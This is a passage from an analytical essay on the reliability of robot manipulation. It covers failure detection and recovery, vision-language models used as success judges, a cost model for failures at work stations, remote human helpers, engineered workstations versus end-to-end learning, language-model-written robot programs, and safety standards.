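Recovery seems to be a bigger obstacle than detection in these tests. Across 30,000 episodes on all the LIBERO tasks, only 29 failures occurred without an alarm, yet most failures remained. *Body and Soul* (2026) also identifies recovery as the bottleneck, and cites a study that predicted a VLA's failures early but found no reliable benefit from any of four interventions. Moving the arm back doesn't correct a wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of the order of steps, and *Body and Soul* estimates that 43 percent of failures involve such a decision.

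A learned recovery system can choose where to resume, as in *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), where the system picks a familiar intermediate state for the policy to aim for. It succeeded in 61 percent of 90 real trials where researchers deliberately shifted the gripper or the target object. Even with perfect detection, recovery at that rate would raise a policy's success rate from 95 percent to only about 98 percent. A policy trained on recoveries can also correct some mistakes without waiting for an alarm.

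Sometimes the robot needs a different sequence of skills. For example, it may have to fetch a hook before it can grasp a block that has rolled out of reach. Agia's planner estimates the chance that each skill in a sequence will succeed, given the state the previous one should leave, and looks for the sequence with the highest product of these chances. In a later version, a language model proposes the sequences. Agia designed these planners to plan from the start of a task, but the same calculation could begin from the state after a failure, provided the robot recognised that state correctly.

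*Recova* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent monitors progress, selects a learned or programmed recovery, and checks that the scene is workable before the task resumes. If no recovery fits, a person demonstrates one, which the robot can use next time.

When no recovery is available, the robot should stop safely. Freezing isn't always safe, since a robot holding a full cup has to keep holding it or set it down. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and let it resume once the area is clear, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). A stop prevents further damage but leaves the task unfinished. A remote operator can often finish it, even after failures that nobody planned for, but false alarms then add to the cost of the service.

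### Failures that the robot reports as successes

A silent failure is one that the robot reports as a success, so it triggers no recovery. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 reported successes on each of two simulated tasks and found that 48 percent were false on the transfer task and 32 percent on the insertion task. The simulation varied friction widely, so these aren't rates to expect in a factory, but they show how unreliable a robot's own report can be.

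Many developers now ask a vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77 percent balanced accuracy. Models did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, but none exceeded 60 percent on assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as fully seating a peg.

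When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene improved the best model by 2.3 points. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the best available accuracy may now be higher.

Some detectors mostly miss failures, while others mostly reject successes. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots and correctly rejected 90 percent of the failures, but it also rejected about a third of the successes. A station that retried every rejected episode would repeat many tasks it had already completed.

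Judging progress during a task is also difficult. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly placed 57.4 percent of video frames into one of five levels of progress. It did better at finding specific moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy there was 91.3 percent, with an average error of just under a second, which could still be enough to overfill a small cup.

A judge trained for one kind of robot can be much more accurate. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 52,600 episode records, and it reached 95.2 percent balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from a single robot model. But in *FailBench*, the models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general ones. The results probably differ because *FailBench* tested its models on many unfamiliar robots and cameras, which is less of a concern for a factory with one type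 of station.

Suppose such a judge correctly classifies 95 percent of successes and 95 percent of failures, and checks 1,000 episodes from a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time. It passes about 941 episodes, including an average of 0.5 failures, so more than 99.9 percent of the passed episodes are successes. The other 59 need a second look, though most of them are also successes. A judge can therefore be valuable despite its false alarms if a second look takes little effort.

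This calculation assumes that the judge catches all kinds of failure equally well, but the failures that remain may be the hardest to see, such as a part that stops a millimetre short. If the judge caught only half of them, about one passed item in 190 would be bad. *FailBench* used only video, but four of its sources also recorded force or sound. Those signals might help most with the assembly tasks, which the models judged poorly.

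## How reliable is reliable enough, and can the workstation make up the difference?

A laundry may tolerate one bad item in 190, but the same rate could be disastrous in a factory that makes brakes. We can roughly compare such cases by putting a price on each failure. If a station runs $n$ cycles a day, fails in a fraction $q$ of them and loses $c$ dollars per failure, failures cost $nqc$ dollars a day. The robot pays for itself if that is less than the daily labour cost it saves minus the robot's own daily cost.

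### The same 96 percent at two stations

Agility Robotics leases out Digit, a humanoid that carries totes in warehouses, for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee, or $107,000 a year over five years, according to the company's securities filing cited in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026). Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour with benefits.

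Suppose a robot at that price runs the station with 2,000 cycles a day, and a person would work at the same pace. Each day, the robot replaces 24 hours of labour worth $732 and costs $293, which leaves $439 to pay for failures.

The two failure costs below are invented. In the cheap case, a remote helper on the same wage spends 30 seconds on each failure, which costs 25 cents. In the expensive case, each failure stops a line for ten minutes while 20 people wait, which costs $102 in wages alone.

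| Success rate | Failures per day | Daily gain with a remote helper | Daily gain with a stopped line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | $388 | −$19,894 |
| 96% | 80 | $419 | −$7,694 |
| 99% | 20 | $434 | −$1,594 |
| 99.9% | 2 | $438 | $236 |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | $439 | $419 |

At the 96 percent success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial, the first station makes money, but the second loses a lot because it needs about 99.8 percent to break even. Going from 96 to 99.9 percent is worth only $20 a day at the first station, so its owner has little reason to pay for higher reliability.

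Reliability doesn't always determine whether a robot saves money. On a single 40-hour shift, Digit costs about $51 an hour, so it would lose money even if it never failed. Rojas puts the break-even point at about 68 hours a week, assuming Digit works as fast as a person, but Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves per hour. Rojas also cites an estimate that matching one worker takes roughly two humanoids, and a second robot would cut the $439 to $146.

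### People make mistakes too

So far the model compares the robot with a worker who never makes a mistake. A fairer comparison would count only the failures the robot has beyond those a real worker would have.

*Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods* measured how often people took the wrong item from storage bins. They were wrong in 6.86 percent of picks with a paper list, 2.31 percent when lights marked the right bin, and 1.2 percent (21 errors in 1,775 picks) with a third system, pick-by-point. Each participant made only 25 picks per system, so experienced workers would probably do better. But warehouses report errors too. In an undated survey described in SupplyChainBrain's *Despite Knowing Danger of Inventory Mis-Picks, Industry Still Relies on Paper Lists*, more than half of companies had a pick rate below 97 percent, and a wrong pick cost about $22 on average.

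At $22 per failure, the robot in the model would have to succeed 99 percent of the time to break even with a perfect worker, but only 97.8 percent of the time to break even with one who errs in 1.2 percent of picks. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time would make fewer errors than the people with paper lists, 80 a day instead of 137. This treats all errors as equal, though, and a person who drops a parcel usually picks it up again without anyone counting the drop.

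Speed comparisons are easier to find. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, a 2016 review of the contest, estimates that a person could sort about 400 items an hour with minimal errors, while the best robot managed about 30 and failed 16 percent of the time. *Stow* (2025) describes Amazon robots that push items into fabric storage pods. In March 2025 they averaged 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor. The two jobs differ, so these numbers don't measure progress exactly, but the later robots were close to human speed in ordinary operation.

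### How many robots can one person rescue?

Remote help is cheap only if one person can look after many robots. If each robot needs $\lambda$ interventions an hour and each takes $s$ seconds of the helper's time, the largest number of robots the helper could serve without a break is

$$N = \frac{3600}{\lambda s}.$$

The 96 percent station needs 3.3 interventions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds, one helper can cover at most 36 robots. That limit rises to 144 robots at 99 percent and 1,440 at 99.9 percent. The humanoid in *Habilis-β*, with about 26 interventions an hour, would need a helper for every four or five robots.

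In practice one helper has to cover fewer robots, because several can fail at once. If failures come at random and repair times vary around 30 seconds, a failed robot waits about two minutes on average for a helper who covers 36 robots, and the robots lose 12 percent of their working time. With 18 robots, the average wait is about 23 seconds.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in which the robot stops or asks for help, and pairs it with the success rate achieved with that help. Both are needed because a robot can raise its success rate by constantly asking for help. The intervention rate also limits how many robots one person can serve. If the packing robots at the company Ultra needed a person 3.6 percent of the time, which is one reading of their 96.4 percent autonomy, one person could serve at most 28 of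 them.

Two companies have disclosed higher ratios. Telexistence makes robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores, and people in the Philippines take over when a robot fails. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino teleoperators fuel Japan’s retail AI boom*, the robots falter about 4 percent of the time, and each operator handles up to 50 of them for $250 to $315 a month. In a blog post, the chip maker NVIDIA gives a success rate above 98 percent and says that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If all 50 robots were in stores that busy, a 4 percent failure rate would mean a rescue every 43 seconds around the clock. Righting a toppled bottle through a virtual-reality headset could easily take longer, so one operator can probably handle 50 robots only in quieter stores. At those wages, a 30-second rescue costs less than two cents, which gives the company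 less reason to eliminate failures.

The other company is Plus One Robotics, whose robots sort parcels and unload pallets. Intel RealSense's *Plus One Robotics does the heavy lifting*, a supplier's undated page, also says that one person can manage up to 50 robots. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* reports that people intervened remotely in 1.5 percent of picks across 60 robots (3.8 million of 250 million), and that each intervention stopped the robot for 5 to 10 seconds. If those picks took place in a single year, each robot needed help about seven times an hour, and 50 robots would keep one person busy for 30 to 60 minutes of every hour. The ratio is plausible, but only because the helper resolves most problems on a screen in seconds.

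Plus One estimates that 300,000 interventions cost $15 million, or $50 each, if someone in the warehouse walks to the robot, and $750,000, or $2.50 each, if someone helps remotely. It says remote helpers can fix more than 98 percent of problems. If they fixed 98 percent of the problems at the 96 percent station and someone walked over for the rest, the help would cost $276 a day and the robot would still pay for itself. Sending someone every time would cost $4,000 a day.

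But the $50 figure may be far too high for a typical failure. Plus One also says that the 3.8 million remote interventions saved its customers nearly $5 million in 2023, or $1.30 each. On that basis, a local intervention would cost about $3.80, and sending someone to all 80 failures would be affordable. The company doesn't reconcile the two figures, so a buyer would need to measure the cost at its own site.

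Averages also hide the days when many robots fail together. Plus One's head of operations, Christina Gomez-Terry, argued in an interview with Robotics and Automation News (2026) that a robotics company is ultimately judged by its worst day. Plus One mentions that parcels get bigger and change colour before the year-end holidays. If new packaging raised the failure rate from 4 to 12 percent, the 18 robots that one helper served comfortably would need one and a half helpers.

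### Good old-fashioned engineering

A company can design the workstation to reduce failures instead of paying for them. The best-known advocate of this approach is Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) defends methods that combine separate modules with step-by-step calculations in geometry and physics, writing that they "can be fully understood and often guaranteed to perform reliably". A team can test, fix or replace each module without retraining the rest.

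Goldberg argues that robots have too little training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of remotely controlled robot recordings amounted to about one year. In Goldberg's view, simulated contact is too inaccurate to fill the gap, and ordinary video doesn't show precise finger motions. The best remaining source is robots at work. But nobody will put a robot to work until it is reliable, so Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to use, then learning from the data they collect.

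The gap has narrowed since then. Generalist's half a million hours of manipulation data come to about 57 years. But the case for engineering the workstation doesn't depend on the gap's exact size, because several failures that are hard to solve through learning have simple physical fixes. A feeder that presents one part at a time, always at the same height, keeps the robot from closing its gripper too high, as it can over a half-empty bin. A hood with its own lamps blocks glare from a window. A fixture holds a part in a known position, which reduces the number of starting positions the policy has to handle.

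Conventional control can also take over the easy stages. The earlier task, with five learned stages at 99 percent each, fails 98 times a day. (The rates in this example are invented.) If programmed motions handle three of the stages at 99.99 percent, failures drop to about 40. Each of the two learned stages could also have a sensor, such as a pressure gauge that shows whether a suction cup is holding anything. If the sensors detect 99 percent of failures and a retry then works 90 percent of the time, about five failures a day remain. The station then succeeds 99.75 percent of the time with the same learned policy.

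Some of the best numbers in the field come from working systems of this mixed kind. Ambi's machines combine learning with conventional motion planning and had sorted more than 100 million parcels by 2025. Goldberg counts this as 22 years of robot data, which implies about 520 parcels an hour. The machines drop a parcel "a few times an hour", and people help out. If "a few" means three, the machines succeed with about 99.4 percent of parcels.

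In a randomised test at Amazon, stowing robots worked about 7 percent faster with a learned estimate of risk than with a simpler statistical one. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) compared a learned method for choosing suction picks with hand-written rules, using a million packages for each version. That is enough trials to detect small improvements when reliability is already very high, but a laboratory could hardly run so many.

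Engineered systems can be slow. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a robot that stocks supermarket shelves and succeeds with 98.3 percent of objects, but it takes 68 seconds per item, longer than a person takes when operating the robot remotely. At that speed, restocking 1,000 drinks would take 19 hours.

### The cost of engineering every site

Supporters of end-to-end learning, in which one network turns images into motions, reply that fixtures and special programs take engineering time at every site and make the robot less flexible. Ultra makes this case in the article from Physical Intelligence. It says traditional automation was often too rigid to be practical, and could not handle order packing because of the varied items, soft packaging and other companies' machines. Ultra says vision-language-action models improve with "data scale rather than engineering hours", and that its robots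 fit into existing workstations and start useful work within hours.

The cost model shows when each side is likely to be right. Suppose $50,000 of engineering raises a station's reliability from 96 to 99.9 percent. The work pays for itself in about a week if each failure stops the line, but takes nearly seven years if a remote helper deals with failures for 25 cents each, and the product will probably have changed long before then. A company with a hundred different sites might have to pay the $50,000 a hundred times, whereas it could deploy a better policy to all of them at once.

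Ultra's own system isn't purely end-to-end either, since it breaks tasks into subtasks and relies on a remote team to correct mistakes. Goldberg accepts that learning without hand-built models will eventually surpass conventional engineering, so much of the disagreement is about timing. Roboticists debated the question on stage at their main conference in May 2025. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the conclusion that the field will probably need both data and models, and that it's unsettled which matters more.

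### Programs written by a language model

If a language model can do the engineering, a custom program for each site becomes much cheaper. Wei, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-CaP-0*, explain how Claude Opus 5.5 developed the robot programs that succeeded in 92.1 percent of trials. Each program calls ready-made functions for perception and motion, and the model improves it in a loop:

1. The model writes a program from the task instruction and images of the workspace.
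2. It chooses what to do next. It can revise the code, run it on the robot, test part of it in a simulator it builds itself, or ask for a demonstration.
3. For a demonstration, a person moves the robot's arms by hand. The model receives the video, the path of the arms and the joint positions at key moments.
4. The model uses the results to revise the program, with at most ten occasions per task on which a person resets the scene after its trials.

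The researchers then froze each program for testing, though it still used the robot's cameras.

Wei and colleagues chose this procedure after comparing six ways of developing a program to plug in a charger:

| Help available to the model | Success in 30 trials | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and videos of human hands, on request | 73% | 3.8 hours |
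| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 87% | 3.7 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours |
| Demonstrations at the start, then simulation only | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Advice, demonstrations and simulation, on request | 100% | 2.6 hours |

The program developed in simulation failed on the real robot before it grasped the plug. The simulator left out the real depth camera's blind regions at close range, so the program probably relied on measurements it couldn't get. Each row comes from a single development run, so another run might have put the middle rows in a different order.

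The 19 failures in the 240 trials came from seven of the eight tasks. Packing bags of bread failed five times. Uncapping a bottle, putting flowers in a vase and packing shoes failed three times each, nesting cups and turning a parcel twice each, and plating chicken once. Wei and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. The charger task had no failures in its 30 trials, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent.

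These programs aren't more reliable than good learned policies, and even the fastest averaged 58 seconds per run, too slow for the 43-second station. Their advantage is that an engineer can read them, find the step that failed and change it. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a proposal from another project, CaP-X, to have written code handle the order of steps and recovery while a learned policy handles the fine movements.

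### When a failure can hurt someone

The cost model does not apply where a failure can injure a person, and task success is then a poor measure of safety. A robot can complete 99.99 percent of its tasks while swinging its arm dangerously fast, and a fence can keep people safe from a robot that drops half its parts. O'Brien (2026) notes in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* that earlier industrial robots typically have to be fenced off because they are so large and fast.

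Companies now want to remove the fence. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports on a new version of Digit designed to work close to people. Agility told The Robot Report that this "cooperative safety" is critical to wider adoption of humanoids. A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely because it may fall over if someone cuts the power.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an assessment of the hazards to people and protective functions such as an emergency stop, but it doesn't set a success rate for the task. By default, its 2011 edition required the controls behind those functions to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The station with a 99.9 percent policy fails every 12 hours, about 80,000 times as often. Showing the lower rate by trials alone would take more than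 300 years of failure-free operation, so engineers rely on duplicate circuits and components with known failure rates. It therefore makes sense to keep protective functions separate from the learned policy, as Humanoid does with its force cut-off.

In some jobs, doing the task wrong is itself dangerous. If a care robot hands a patient pills four times a day and is right 99.9 percent of the time, that patient gets a wrong dose every 250 days on average. At 99.99 percent, a service with 10,000 patients would still make four such mistakes a day. A drawer that opens only when a scanned barcode matches the prescription could prevent many of them, however the policy was trained. An equivalent check is much harder to design for a robot that steadies someone climbing out of a bath.
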